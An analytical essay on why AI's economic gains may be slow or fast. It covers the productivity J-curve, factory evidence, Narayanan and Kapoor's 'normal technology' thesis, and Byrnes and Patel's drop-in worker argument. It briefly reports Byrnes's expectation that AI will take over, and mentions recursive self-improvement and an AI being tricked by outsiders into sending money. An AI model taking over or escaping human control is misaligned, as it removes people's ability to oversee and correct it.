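Even after a firm commits to AI, the gains can take time to show in its accounts. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) explains this as a measurement problem. Technologies with many uses, such as electricity, computers and AI, require firms to invest in new procedures, trained staff and reorganized work, which accountants and statisticians mostly don't count as assets.

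For the wholesaler, the J-curve would develop as follows:

1. Eight of the 400 employees spend a year preparing for the agents. The firm sells about 2% less than it otherwise would, with the same number of staff, so its measured productivity falls by 2%.
2. The eight employees have produced something valuable, namely clean records and a new way of working. Neither the firm's balance sheet nor the national accounts include it. If they did, productivity would not have fallen.
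3. The eight return to their usual jobs and the agents start work. Sales rise above their old level. Statisticians see more output from the same staff and equipment, and credit all of it to productivity, although part of it is the return on the earlier investment.
4. Once the firm is only maintaining its new system, the hidden investment and the hidden return grow at the same rate, and measured productivity growth is accurate again.

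For a whole economy, Brynjolfsson and colleagues derive the size of the error. With only one kind of new capital, it is

true TFP growth − measured TFP growth = h × s × (growth of investment − growth of the capital stock)

Suppose each dollar of counted investment in AI comes with $3 of hidden investment, and counted investment is 1% of output. If AI investment grows 30% a year while the capital stock grows 10%, official figures will understate TFP growth by 0.6 percentage points. If investment growth later falls to 4%, they will overstate it by about 0.2 points. Measured TFP growth therefore dips below the true rate while investment is accelerating and rises above it after investment slows.

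Share prices reflect hidden investment, because investors pay for assets that a balance sheet omits. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite an earlier study in which each dollar of computer equipment was associated with as much as $12 of market value. In the final version of their paper, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) estimate that counting the hidden investment in computer hardware and software would raise the level of American TFP at the end of 2017 by 15.9%. Share prices also reflect monopoly power and optimism, so this method could overstate the hidden assets.

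The J-curve can explain why a useful technology has no visible effect at first, but a firm that wasted its money on a useless one would show the same dip. Nine in ten executives reported no effect from AI, which is compatible with a J-curve but is not evidence for one until a rise appears.

### Early losses at American factories

The most detailed evidence on what follows adoption comes from manufacturing. In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) worked with the Census Bureau to add questions about AI to a mandatory 2021 survey of factories. They also followed about 55,000 manufacturing firms from 2012 to 2017, and the survivors until 2021. The surveys predate ChatGPT, so they cover AI such as machine vision, speech recognition and automated vehicles. About 23% of plants used any of these technologies in 2021.

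McElheran and colleagues estimated the early loss in three ways:

| Comparison | Difference in TFP for a one-standard-deviation increase in AI use |
|---|---|
| Between plants in 2021, allowing for size, age, equipment, management and other factors | 1.3% lower |
| Between plants in 2021, using only the differences in AI use that go with whether managers reported a lack of AI expertise | About 44% lower |
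| Within the same firms, 2012 to 2017 | About 2% lower |

Well-run plants tend to adopt AI early, so a simple comparison could hide any harm it does to productivity. McElheran and colleagues therefore looked for a factor that made adoption more likely but did not otherwise affect productivity. They chose whether a plant reported a shortage of AI skills. The resulting 44% estimate applies only to marginal adopters, the plants that used AI heavily because they had the skills and otherwise would not have. These plants were about 3% of the sample, and many had little digital data to train AI on.

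There are also statistical reasons to doubt the number. Plants that reported no shortage of skills used AI only about 8% more, so even a slight direct link between the managers' answers and productivity would greatly distort the estimate. McElheran and colleagues ran several checks and found no sign of such a link. But the figure has changed between drafts. MIT Sloan's *The 'productivity paradox' of AI adoption in manufacturing firms*, an article on an earlier version, gives the loss as about 60 percentage points. The estimates of 1% to 2% are a better guide to the typical plant, though measurement errors may make them too small.

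The losses were at least partly real. Plants that used more AI held more half-finished goods, bought more robots and cut staff, all signs of disrupted production. In the measurement account of the J-curve, by contrast, firms look less productive than they are because their investment is hidden. Real losses make the J-curve itself a barrier to adoption, because a factory's owner has to decide whether to risk them before knowing whether the gains will follow.

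Firms that used AI by 2017 and were still in the data in 2021 had grown faster than others in sales, employment and output per worker. Greater AI use was associated with employment growth of 0.8% over those four years, while employment in manufacturing as a whole fell 1.5%. Younger plants did best, with about 2% higher growth in labor productivity. Because the comparison leaves out firms that failed, these figures overstate the growth a firm could expect when it decided to adopt AI.

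Older plants lost the most. Roughly half of their loss came from abandoning management practices that had worked well, such as reviewing performance figures with ordinary workers and making sure everyone knew the production targets. Firms trying to enter new markets had smaller early losses.

McElheran and colleagues couldn't establish how long the dip lasts, because they don't know when each plant adopted AI and their performance data end in 2022. The recovery appears within about four years of the 2017 survey, but some firms may have adopted AI well before the survey. If the pattern holds elsewhere, each firm's dip accounts for a delay of several years. A delay of decades would require firms to adopt AI at very different times, or to go through repeated dips as they extend it to more of their work.

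### AI that does the integration work

Earlier technologies were expensive to adopt partly because people had to do all the work of fitting them into the business, such as redesigning factories around electric motors. Today's AI can do some of this work. For example, it can write the software that links an agent to an old stock system, or match duplicate supplier records.

Suppose the wholesaler's $1.0 million consists of $0.4 million for connecting software, $0.2 million for cleaning data, and $0.4 million for training staff, redesigning jobs and settling who answers for mistakes. If AI did the software and data work at a tenth of the price, the total would fall to $0.46 million, well below the $0.79 million at which the firm stops waiting. The dip would also be shallower, because fewer employees would leave their usual work to prepare for the agents, and shorter if the AI also worked faster.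 But if the firm expected AI to be able to do this only next year, it would have another reason to wait.

The remaining $0.4 million is harder to automate. At the older factories, roughly half the loss came from abandoned management practices, which better software would not have restored. AI might help managers notice that workers no longer knew the production targets, but the managers would still have to act on it. The Diff's *Technological Progress is a Stack of S-Curves* argues that the dip gets shallower as more firms adopt a technology and build their habits around it. This would help late adopters most, so it too could encourage firms to wait.

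Direct evidence is scarce, but software development should be the first place to look for it because AI does so much of the work there. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) argues that the field is still at the bottom of its J-curve. Developers have the tools, but their employers have been slower to invest in precise specifications, ways of checking the code and rules for using it. If that is right, AI has moved the integration work from writing code to deciding what the code should do and whether to trust it. The paper applies an existing theory to software and doesn't measure the cost of either kind of work.

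*The Innovation Tax* (2026) dates each American bank's adoption of generative AI from the first mention of it in the bank's financial filings. Relative to the comparison banks, adopters' return on assets was about 0.1 percentage points lower in the quarter before that mention and 0.3 points higher in the quarter of the mention. The paper treats this as a J-curve in which banks pay for preparation first and profit later. But a turnaround within three months would be remarkably fast. It seems more likely that banks started to talk about AI when business was going well, or when a project that had begun much earlier was ready to show to investors.

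Brynjolfsson credits AI with part of the recent acceleration in American productivity. In February 2026 he said the country was moving from the investment phase of the J-curve to a "harvest phase". The Decoder notes that he co-founded an AI consulting firm. EIG found mixed evidence that the sectors that had adopted more AI by 2025 contributed more to the acceleration.

Firms' spending plans also fit poorly with the idea that AI investments are already paying off. The median firm surveyed by Baslandze and colleagues invested $2,000 in AI in 2025 and planned to invest $35,000 in 2026. Under the J-curve formula, official figures should understate TFP growth while investment accelerates this quickly. An early jump in measured TFP growth would therefore be good evidence that AI had made the dip much shallower than it was for earlier technologies. As of May 2026, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab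 had found no such jump.

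## The argument that impact will be slow however capable AI becomes

Narayanan and Kapoor expect the economic impact of AI to take decades. If AI can do more of the integration work as it improves, adoption should speed up with each new model, but they doubt that this will shorten the wait much. They first made their case in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, and restated it that September in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, where they write, "There is a long causal chain between AI capability increases and societal impact."

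Their argument has four premises:

1. AI affects the economy when people use it, not when researchers invent it.
2. The path from invention to full effect runs through products, early adoption and adaptation, and each stage has its own speed limit.
3. Many of these limits lie outside the technology, in habits, organizations and laws.
4. A more capable model changes the technology but leaves the outside limits in place.

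Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the impact will be slow even if capabilities keep advancing fast, a condition readers often miss. They found it strange that interest in their essay rose in August 2025, after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people. Their forecast doesn't assume that progress will stall, so neither a weak model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's confidence in it. The essay applies the argument even to a world where the invention of new methods speeds up without limit.

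Narayanan and Kapoor present the forecast as their median outcome and attach no probabilities. They accept that the whole thesis might be wrong, and think this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better successors without human help.

### A speed limit at each stage

Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference illustrate the stages with examples from software. The limits in the table come mostly from the essay.

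| Stage | Example from software | What limits its speed |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Hardware, cost, researchers crowding around the same ideas |
| Products | AI code editors | Unreliability, safety testing, knowledge that firms never wrote down |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps | Learning and habit |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalization | The structure of organizations, social norms, laws |

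The limits are easiest to see where mistakes have serious consequences. Narayanan and Kapoor listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about people by predicting their behavior, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most use simple statistical methods that are decades old, and none uses transformers, the design behind today's language models.

Narayanan and Kapoor attribute much of this lag to safety concerns, because complex models can fail in ways that testers don't foresee. For example, the health-software company Epic developed a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in Epic's own tests but missed two-thirds of the cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so its test results partly reflected diagnoses that doctors had already made.

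Self-driving cars show how the need for safety slows learning. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop, in which better driving lets developers collect better data, but the process took more than two decades because developers had to be cautious in expanding each round of testing.

Ordinary offices have a milder version of the problem. Much of a firm's knowledge exists only in its employees' heads, so an AI product may have to learn the work separately in each firm. Privacy concerns also stop firms from pooling what their systems learn.

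These examples show that speed limits exist, but some of them come from the technology itself. Better auditing might have caught Epic's mistake, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect auditing to improve. A more reliable agent would need less supervision in an office. By contrast, society's reluctance to let AI developers experiment on patients or on economic policy is a limit from outside the technology.

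The conclusion also needs a stronger premise than that *many* limits lie outside the technology. For the impact to take decades however capable AI becomes, those limits would have to take decades by themselves, because better AI could shorten the other delays. Suppose the wholesaler must wait three years for a new stock system and one year for a legal review, and the two run side by side. If AI could build the stock system in six months, the total delay would fall from three years to the one year needed for the legal review.

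Some of those limits are also choices. In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor write that many limits on AI's power "are (and should be) external" to it. The essay presents "AI is normal technology" as a description, a prediction and a prescription. If governments ignored the prescription and removed the limits, the impact could come sooner.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't extend the argument to misuse. An attacker doesn't have to wait for an organization to adopt AI, so a dangerous capability can have effects soon after it appears. This exception suggests that the delay comes mainly from existing organizations, and that people who can use AI without reorganizing a company may move much faster.

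### How long earlier technologies took

The forecast that AI's economic impact will take decades rests largely on history, above all the economic historian Paul David's account of electrification. Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882, but electric power had little visible effect on productivity statistics for nearly forty years afterward.

Narayanan and Kapoor stress that inertia alone does not explain why factories were slow to electrify, because electrification at first brought them no large gain in efficiency. The gains came when owners redesigned the whole factory layout around the production line. Owners also had to change how they organized work and whom they hired, and they could learn how to do so only through experiments across many industries.

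David gave another reason for the delay, which applies less well to AI. A factory built for steam power could run for decades, and its owner had little reason to abandon it while it still worked. Most firms can change their software and job descriptions more easily than their buildings, although the wholesaler's twenty-year-old stock system shows that software can last a long time too.

Hybrid corn spread faster than factory electrification. *Reflexive AI usage is now a baseline expectation at Shopify*, a newsletter article, summarizes a 1943 study in which the sociologists Bryce Ryan and Neal Gross interviewed 259 farmers in two Iowa communities. Nearly all of them switched to hybrid seed between the late 1920s and the early 1940s. Adoption followed an S-shaped curve, slow at first, then fast, then slow again when few holdouts remained. Most farmers first heard about the seed from dealers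 and salesmen, but their neighbors did more to persuade them.

In 1957 the economist Zvi Griliches explained why some states adopted hybrid corn much later than others. Breeders had to develop suitable seed for each region, and they started where they expected the best market. Farmers then switched faster where the new seed raised their profits more.

Farmers needed seed suited to their region, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that developers will adapt AI separately to each sector and sometimes to each organization. But if farmers adopted the seed faster when the gain was larger, firms may also adopt AI faster as it becomes more capable and offers a larger gain. That would count against the argument that impact will be slow however capable AI becomes.

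On an S-curve, a technology that will take fifteen years to spread can look the same in its first few years as one that will take forty. The finding that about a quarter of American firms use AI is consistent with either timeline.

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), by the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn, covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, but they adopted newer technologies sooner than older ones. This average is not a forecast for AI in American firms, because it includes many poor countries and measures when a country takes up a technology rather than when its productivity rises.

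In later work with Martí Mestieri, Comin found that poor countries had caught up with rich ones in how soon they adopt new technologies, but had fallen further behind in how intensively they use them.

Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* concludes that people are adopting AI faster than most technologies in history, and that adoption in general has sped up. Narayanan and Kapoor question such comparisons. About 40% of American adults used generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product, whereas 20% used a personal computer within three years. But a computer was expensive, and people who bought one may have used it for many more hours. Narayanan and Kapoor think generative AI may have spread more slowly than the computer when measured by intensity of use.

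Electrification is also only one episode. The economist Paul Krugman considers it a good comparison for AI, but he gives equal weight to the productivity boom after the Second World War, which had no radical new technology behind it, and to the boom that computers brought in the 1990s and 2000s, which ended disappointingly early. If AI followed the same pattern as computers, its effect on growth could be short-lived as well as late.

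The history makes a lag of decades plausible when gains require firms to reorganize. It gives much less support for such a lag when buyers can directly replace what they used before, as Iowa farmers did with hybrid seed. It also can't show that the lag is unrelated to how good the technology is, and the case of hybrid corn suggests that the two are related.

### Deployment and diffusion

Both camps cite current figures on AI use but often mean different things by them. In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor object that people who call AI adoption rapid often mean only that companies deploy new capabilities at once to hundreds of millions of users. Measuring diffusion requires knowing how many people use those capabilities, for how long and for what.

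They are especially critical of a popular chart in which ChatGPT reaches 100 million users in about two months, much faster than earlier services. Facebook, Instagram and Twitter grew slowly at first because a social network has little use until a person's friends join. Spotify initially required an invitation, and Netflix charged a subscription for a small catalog. The chart also stops after two months, long enough for curious people to try a product but not for anyone to rebuild their work around it. According to the guide, ChatGPT had only about 200 million users a year later.

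Growth then picked up again. In October 2025 OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users, so ChatGPT kept gaining users after the curious had tried it. But the number of users is weak evidence of how much work they do with it.

The guide puts daily use of ChatGPT's "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, at under 1% of users. GPT-5 raised that share by turning on this reasoning automatically for some questions. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in August 2025 that daily use had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers. The guide's figure therefore seems to describe only free users.

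This rise supports both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor see GPT-5 as evidence that AI companies now depend on building better products, as their framework predicts. But use among free users rose at least sevenfold within days without anyone having to learn a new habit. A badly designed menu largely explained what had looked like people being slow to change their behavior. Other barriers that seem to lie with users may also be faults in the product.

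Data on working hours are more informative than user counts. The essay cites a survey from August 2024 in which generative AI assisted with 0.5% to 3.5% of American work hours. Assuming AI saves a quarter of the time in which people use it, that implied a gain in labor productivity of 0.125% to 0.875%. In the winter of 2025–26, American employees reported using AI for 1.8 hours a week, which is 4.5% of a 40-hour week. The surveys asked different people different questions, but together they suggest that use has increased from a very low level.

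Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), economists at the Federal Reserve, reach a similar view in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*. They find that adoption is growing rapidly but that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. They consider its effect on national productivity small so far, and they attribute the recent acceleration in productivity mostly to causes that predate the spread of generative AI. They disagree with Brynjolfsson, who gives AI part of the credit.

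Some observers outside economics also see slow change. Lambert (2026), in *When will average people feel AI's impact?*, calls AI a rounding error in everyday life and thinks the revolution could take a century. He argues that AI has given most people few tangible new goods and that society resists change more than it used to. Vinsel (2026), in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, writes that people are adopting generative AI in "the most normal way imaginable". These are impressions, and people in 1900 could have said much the same about electric motors, which later transformed factories.

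### AI arrives over existing networks

Before a factory could use electric power, someone had to build a power station, string the wires and make the motors. Firms can use AI through the computers and internet connections they already have, so this part of the historical delay should not recur. That is a good reason to expect a lag shorter than forty years.

Narayanan and Kapoor agree that deployment is now almost instant, but they think this has made diffusion only slightly faster. In their account of electrification, the slow part was redesigning the factories.

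They do accept that AI adoption *feels* much faster than earlier waves, which they attribute to how soon people can use each new capability. In the 1990s, people who wanted the internet at home often waited years for computer prices to fall, which gave them time to learn to use it at work or at a friend's house. Now each new AI capability is available as soon as people hear of it, so they constantly have to decide whether to adopt it, even if they usually decide not to.

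The guide also gives a reason why existing technology might slow AI's impact. Earlier software has already made many parts of office work efficient, and regulation or other outside constraints often cause the delays that remain. If so, AI often speeds up steps that weren't causing the delays. In fields such as law, competitors may also use AI against each other, so their gains partly cancel out.

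Existing networks weaken the comparison with electricity, because a firm that already has computers may have almost no wait for infrastructure. The firm still has to reorganize, and how long that takes depends on how much of the reorganizing AI can do.

### A technology that can help install itself

AI can do some of the work of integrating itself into a firm, whereas an electric motor couldn't redesign a factory and hybrid corn couldn't advise a farmer. There is no close historical precedent for a technology that does so much of its own installation. This is a serious problem for the premise that better AI leaves the limits outside the technology in place, because some of those limits consist of work that people have been slow to do.

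The blog post *AI is not a normal technology* (theahura, 2026) takes this objection furthest. It argues that the central question is whether AI will eventually be able to do everything a person can, including managing other AIs. Developers could pay people to record themselves doing almost any kind of work, then train a model on the recordings. If AI could do all human work, the people who now slow adoption would have no work that only they could do.

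But being able to do a job doesn't give an AI the authority to do it. It could draft a new law on medical liability in a minute, but a legislature would still have to pass it. It could redesign the wholesaler's warehouse, but the owner would have to approve the plan and the suppliers cooperate. *Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* (2026), a blog post, quotes the trading firm Citadel Securities making the related point that an AI's ability to speed up its own improvement doesn't by itself speed up its adoption. This is logically true, but it doesn't establish how slow adoption will be.

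Narayanan offers evidence from software engineering, where AI already writes nearly all the code at many companies. He says companies still need engineers and ship software only moderately faster, although some people had expected software output to soar and engineers to become obsolete. He adds that it remains unclear whether users are better off. He expects the same pattern in other fields, with firms handing AI any work they can specify as a task and people doing the essential but hard-to-define work between tasks. He predicts that even fully automating the tasks in most cognitive jobs would cause no abrupt change.

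The software example deserves weight because AI is unusually capable in that field. But it covers only a short period, probably too short for companies to have reorganized fully. The prediction also assumes that people will keep doing the work between tasks. If AI agents learned to decide what needs doing and to coordinate with one another, people would do less of that work too. Narayanan regards the human bottleneck as good and essential for keeping control over AI, so his forecast is again partly a recommendation.

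AI is already speeding up AI development. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's benchmark scores improved as much in the past year as they previously would have in two years. METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, with substantial uncertainty. Anthropic commissioned the assessment and redacted the evidence that METR found most useful.

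Narayanan and Kapoor's reasoning implies that faster invention shouldn't matter much for the economy, because the outside limits apply at stages after invention. Yet they also say that self-improving AI would make their thesis more likely to be wrong. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk to machine learning researchers, likewise said that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity such as self-improvement. He also argued that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

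If the outside limits were independent of capability, self-improvement would not change the forecast. Conceding that it could makes sense only if a sufficiently capable AI might get around some of those limits. The argument then applies only to AI that is not too different from today's, rather than to all future AI. This makes it easier to defend but less useful for predicting what a much stronger system would do.

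### What would count against the forecast

In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor describe their thesis as a very weak claim that many readers find almost tautological. They say its core is the causal chain from capability to impact, not any particular forecast of what AI will do. A thesis this weak may rule out very little. Hardly anyone denies that people must use AI before it can change the economy, and the chain's four stages could take four years or forty.

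They reply that the thesis conflicts with another worldview, in which a superintelligent AI soon overwhelms every obstacle. People who hold either view tend to find their own obvious. This explains why the thesis is worth stating, but the causal chain doesn't imply a delay of decades. A delay of that length is a separate forecast, and evidence can count against it.

One of Narayanan and Kapoor's testable predictions is that the world in 2027 will look much like 2025. *AI 2027*, by contrast, describes a scenario in which AI rapidly becomes superhuman. National figures for output and employment in late 2026 do look much like those for 2025, but this is only slight evidence for their view over one in which AI transforms the economy in the 2030s. They decline to describe 2035 or 2045 in any detail, because they think the outcome depends on human choices that nobody can predict.

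They also predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. These predictions test their beliefs about how capable AI can become. Even if both turned out to be wrong, firms might still adopt AI slowly, so judging the economic forecast requires other evidence.

The forecast also needs a starting date. If the lag is counted from ChatGPT's release in November 2022, a twenty-year lag would end in 2042, and a forty-year lag, as with electricity, would end in 2062. Broad productive use by 2032 would show that AI had spread far faster than electricity did. But if the count restarts with every major advance, the forecast can never be proved wrong. A fair test would track one capability, such as processing invoices without supervision, from the first reliable product.

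Several observations would count against different parts of the argument:

| Observation | What it would count against |
|---|---|
| Courts, hospitals and insurers replace decades-old statistical models with the newest AI within a few years | Slow diffusion where mistakes are costly |
| Most firms use AI across most of their work by 2032, and their productivity has clearly risen | A lag of decades |
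| An occupation's output soars soon after AI can do all of its specified tasks | A lasting human bottleneck |
| Each generation of AI reaches deep use sooner than the last, although laws stay the same | The claim that better AI can't remove the outside limits |

Record benchmark scores, user counts and data center spending would not refute the forecast, because all three could rise while firms kept working as before. Slow adoption of today's AI would not confirm it either, because people who expect better AI to lower the barriers also expect them to be high now.

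The last row of the table is the most direct test of whether capability matters. Researchers could compare how long similar firms in one industry take to go from drafting entries with AI to letting it post them unattended. If firms that began with a 2026 model took as long as those that began with a 2024 model, Narayanan and Kapoor's claim would gain support. If the later firms took half as long, and not simply because they had learned from the earlier ones, the lag would depend on how good the AI is.

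## The argument that capable AI will remove the barriers

If better AI shortens the time a firm needs to adopt it, a good enough AI might cut that time to almost nothing. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, and Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, argue that it would. They compare AI to a new hire, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor compare it to electricity.

### Hiring an AI instead of installing one

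Byrnes argues that an AI able to do everything skilled, experienced and enterprising immigrants can do could fit into the economy as fast as they do. They find work and become useful within months, sometimes weeks, and nobody has to redesign the economy around them. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, quotes Byrnes and adds that such an AI would be much easier to take on than a person. It could read all of a firm's messages and files in minutes and absorb what the firm's other AI workers had already learned. Hiring people is also risky because employers can't easily tell good applicants from bad ones, whereas a firm that had vetted one AI could start as many copies as it wanted.

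The argument has five steps:

1. Firms regularly take on skilled newcomers, who become productive without the firm reorganizing around them.
2. A fully capable AI could do whatever those newcomers do to fit in.
3. It would be easier to vet, train and copy than a person.
4. Firms would therefore adopt it quickly.
5. Firms are adopting today's AI slowly, so today's AI is not fully capable.

Much of the argument depends on what "fully capable" means. Byrnes (2025), in *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI*, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do what ambitious adults do, such as founding and running companies, learning new skills and working in teams. Patel's standard is an AI that could completely automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs. Neither thinks such an AI exists yet.

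The argument therefore applies only to an AI that is a drop-in worker, meaning it can do a whole job, including learning it. Improvements to a chatbot that fall short of this don't necessarily make adoption faster. If an AI can do 80% of a clerk's job, the firm still has to reorganize the work around the other 20%, and it faces the usual barriers to adopting a tool.

Patel thinks the main thing AI lacks is the ability to learn on the job. He describes a dinner with a biologist whose work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher at the table said it would be easy to train a model to do that. Patel thinks this missed the point, because each laboratory prepares its slides differently and every job contains hundreds of such small tasks. He argues that people are valuable because nobody has to build a training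 program for each task they do.

Patel also cites as evidence AI companies' spending on exercises that train models to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. This spending would be pointless if the models could soon learn such skills by themselves. One answer is that teaching a skill once is cheaper than having every customer's AI learn it separately. Patel accepts this for common tools, but says most jobs also require knowledge specific to one company.

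Patel is "moderately bearish" in the short term because he expects AI to need another five to ten years to learn on the job as well as humans do. But he is "explosively bullish" in the long term, because he expects AGI within a decade or two. He thinks people underestimate AGI because they imagine more of today's AI instead of billions of workers that can copy themselves and merge what they learn.

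Byrnes reaches a similar long-term conclusion from two economic principles. When the number of workers rises, people find new things for them to do, so labor keeps its value. When demand for a manufactured product rises, factories make more of it and it gets cheaper. AGI would be both labor and a manufactured product, so firms would have reason to keep making more of it and finding new work for it. Byrnes thinks the world economy could then grow by far more than 100% a year if AI doesn't take over, but expects that AI will take over.

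A researcher who accepts the argument should give less weight to today's slow adoption when forecasting the future. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, lists the speed of AI progress, the pace of diffusion and the ability of firms to adapt among the separate unknowns that make forecasts about jobs diverge. If Byrnes and Patel are right, the speed of AI progress largely determines the other two.

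### How far the comparison holds

Skilled newcomers fit in quickly partly because firms and governments have spent a long time developing arrangements for employing people. A new purchasing manager at the wholesaler takes an existing job with a standard contract and a boss, and the law settles who is responsible for what. Firms don't yet have comparable arrangements for AI, although they could develop them once and reuse them.

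Not all newcomers fit in quickly, either. An immigrant can find casual work within days, but a skilled surgeon who trained abroad may need years to qualify for the same job in a new country. The first step of the argument holds best for jobs in which skill is all an employer needs to see.

The advantages that Patel lists for AI also carry risks. An AI could read every file in minutes, but few firms would give a new employee access to every file in the first week, because they would worry about leaks and about an outsider tricking the newcomer into sending money or documents. An AI's reading speed therefore helps only once the firm has decided what to let it read.

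Copying a vetted AI worker also copies its faults. A forged invoice that gets past one human clerk may be caught by another with different blind spots, but it is likely to get past every copy of the same AI. AI companies also replace their models every few months, and a firm that depends on its vetting would have to repeat at least some of it each time.

A firm that puts drop-in AI workers into its existing jobs may get cheaper labor but miss the larger gain from reorganizing, as the first factory owners to install electric motors did. The comparison with motors weakens as AI takes on more jobs, because an AI that could do the manager's job could also plan the reorganization. Even without reorganization, replacing most of a firm's paid work would be a far larger change than replacing its power source.

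The core of the argument holds despite these objections. It's hard to believe that a firm would wait forty years if it could rent a worker that was as good as a skilled employee and much cheaper. But the objections do mean that "quickly" is closer to the months or years firms take to change their staff than to the minutes an AI takes to read their files.

### Unwritten knowledge and a slow rollout

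Ethan Mollick, who studies AI and organizations at the Wharton School, emphasizes how messy real firms are. He refers to the garbage can model, an old theory in which problems, solutions and decision-makers often meet at random. Much of the work in such a firm depends on unwritten rules and procedures. For example, the wholesaler's policy might be to pay every supplier after 30 days, but all the clerks know that one dairy is paid within a week because it once kept delivering through a strike.

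Mollick also blames management. According to a summary by Microsoft, which sells AI to businesses, he argues in a piece for *The Economist* that firms hold AI back with IT controls, risk-averse procedures and attempts to fit it into existing structures. Patel, by contrast, writes in a summary reproduced in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* that large companies fail to transform their work with AI because it is hard to get humanlike labor out of it, not because their managers are stodgy.

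Both explanations fit the fact that AI has changed software engineering more than other work. AI is very good at programming, as Patel's account requires. Programmers also work with code, which is already written down, so an AI can read most of what a new colleague would have to learn. Neither explanation is enough by itself, because Bick and colleagues found that workers who did the same tasks often differed in whether they used AI.

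Unwritten knowledge is partly a problem of capability, though. New employees don't know about the dairy either. They learn by asking, watching and making mistakes, and an AI that learned on the job could do the same. Mollick leaves open whether AI must understand a firm's procedures. If a firm can define a good result and provide enough examples, an AI trained on results might work out how to produce it. In the wholesaler's case, somebody would still have to tell the AI that a good result includes keeping the dairy happy. The clerks may be less willing to explain this to a system that could take their jobs than to a new colleague.

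Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, accepts more of Patel's case. When Patel interviewed him in early 2026 for *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Patel said that people use diffusion as an excuse whenever a model can't do something. Amodei answered that slow diffusion is real and isn't caused only by AI's limitations. He expects AI to spread much faster than any earlier technology, "but not infinitely fast".

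He gave the example of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. An individual developer can start using it almost at once, but a large company has to go through several steps:

- Lawyers review the purchase, and the tool has to pass security and compliance checks.
- Senior leaders, who may be far removed from AI, have to understand why they should spend, say, $50 million on it.
- They then explain the decision to managers two levels below them.
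- Someone sets up the accounts and plans how to introduce the tool to perhaps 3,000 developers.
- Staff change security permissions and rewrite old software that checks code before its release. The AI can do the rewriting, but a person has to tell it to.

According to Amodei, startups adopt such products many months before large companies do. Some large companies find these products so productive that they skip parts of their usual purchasing process. Both observations suggest that adoption takes months or a few years, and that firms can speed it up when the gain is large enough. This is much closer to Patel's view than to a lag of decades.

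Claude Code is probably an easy case, however, because software companies buy new tools all the time and their developers can use this one within their existing jobs. Amodei also sells the product, so he has an interest in describing adoption as fast. The steps he lists end once developers have the tool, so they cover adoption but not deep use. In the same interview, he estimated that AI programming tools were speeding up Anthropic's overall work by 15% to 20%, although AI was already writing at least 90% of the code there. METR later estimated that the pace of Anthropic's progress had about doubled, which suggests that the gain has grown a great deal since.

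Patel and Amodei disagree more about whether AI needs to learn on the job than about diffusion. Patel said he had tried for years to build AI tools for simple text tasks, such as picking the best clips from a transcript. He rated the models' work at about seven out of ten, but he couldn't help them improve as he could an employee, so he still hired people. Amodei replied that a model can take in a million tokens (pieces of words) at once, as much as a person reads in days or weeks. He thinks this, along with broader training, may be enough for AI to earn trillions of dollars even if it never learns on the job as people do.

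They agree that AI has not reached the human level yet. Amodei said that everyone in the room would know if there were a "country of geniuses in a data center". So neither man thinks that slow adoption is the only thing keeping today's AI from doing everyone's job.

### Which barriers a more capable AI could remove

Firms face several kinds of barrier, so the claim that more capable AI will remove them combines several claims. In the table, "greater capability" means progress toward a drop-in worker that is reliable and can learn a job.

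| Barrier | Effect of greater capability | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Integration cost | Weakens it | AI can connect software and clean up records. People still have to agree on new jobs and on who answers for mistakes. |
| Skills | Removes most of it | Staff could instruct the AI as they would a colleague. The firm still needs someone who can judge the work. |
| Data access | Weakens it | AI can read messy files and ask about gaps. It can't open files that the firm or a customer won't share. |
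| Uncertain return | Weakens it, but can also prolong it | A firm can test a copy on its own work at low cost. The expectation of better models gives it a reason to wait. |
| Unreliability | Removes it in time | A reliable AI makes few mistakes, but the firm needs evidence of that before it stops checking. |
| Managers' attention | Weakens it | AI can plan and run most of a rollout. Managers still have to set goals and approve the plan. |
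| Legal duty | Leaves it | If the law requires a licensed person to sign, a better AI doesn't change the law. |
| Lack of demand | Mostly leaves it | Cheaper invoices don't bring in customers unless the firm lowers its prices or offers something new. |

In the finance chiefs' survey, firms that had not invested in AI most often cited immature technology, an untrained workforce and privacy risks. A drop-in AI worker would solve the problem of immature technology and most of the training problem. It would only partly solve the privacy problem, which depends on what information the firm is allowed to share as well as how carefully the AI handles it. More capable AI could therefore reduce most of the barriers these firms cite most often. But firms that want to use AI in depth may face different barriers from those that have not started.

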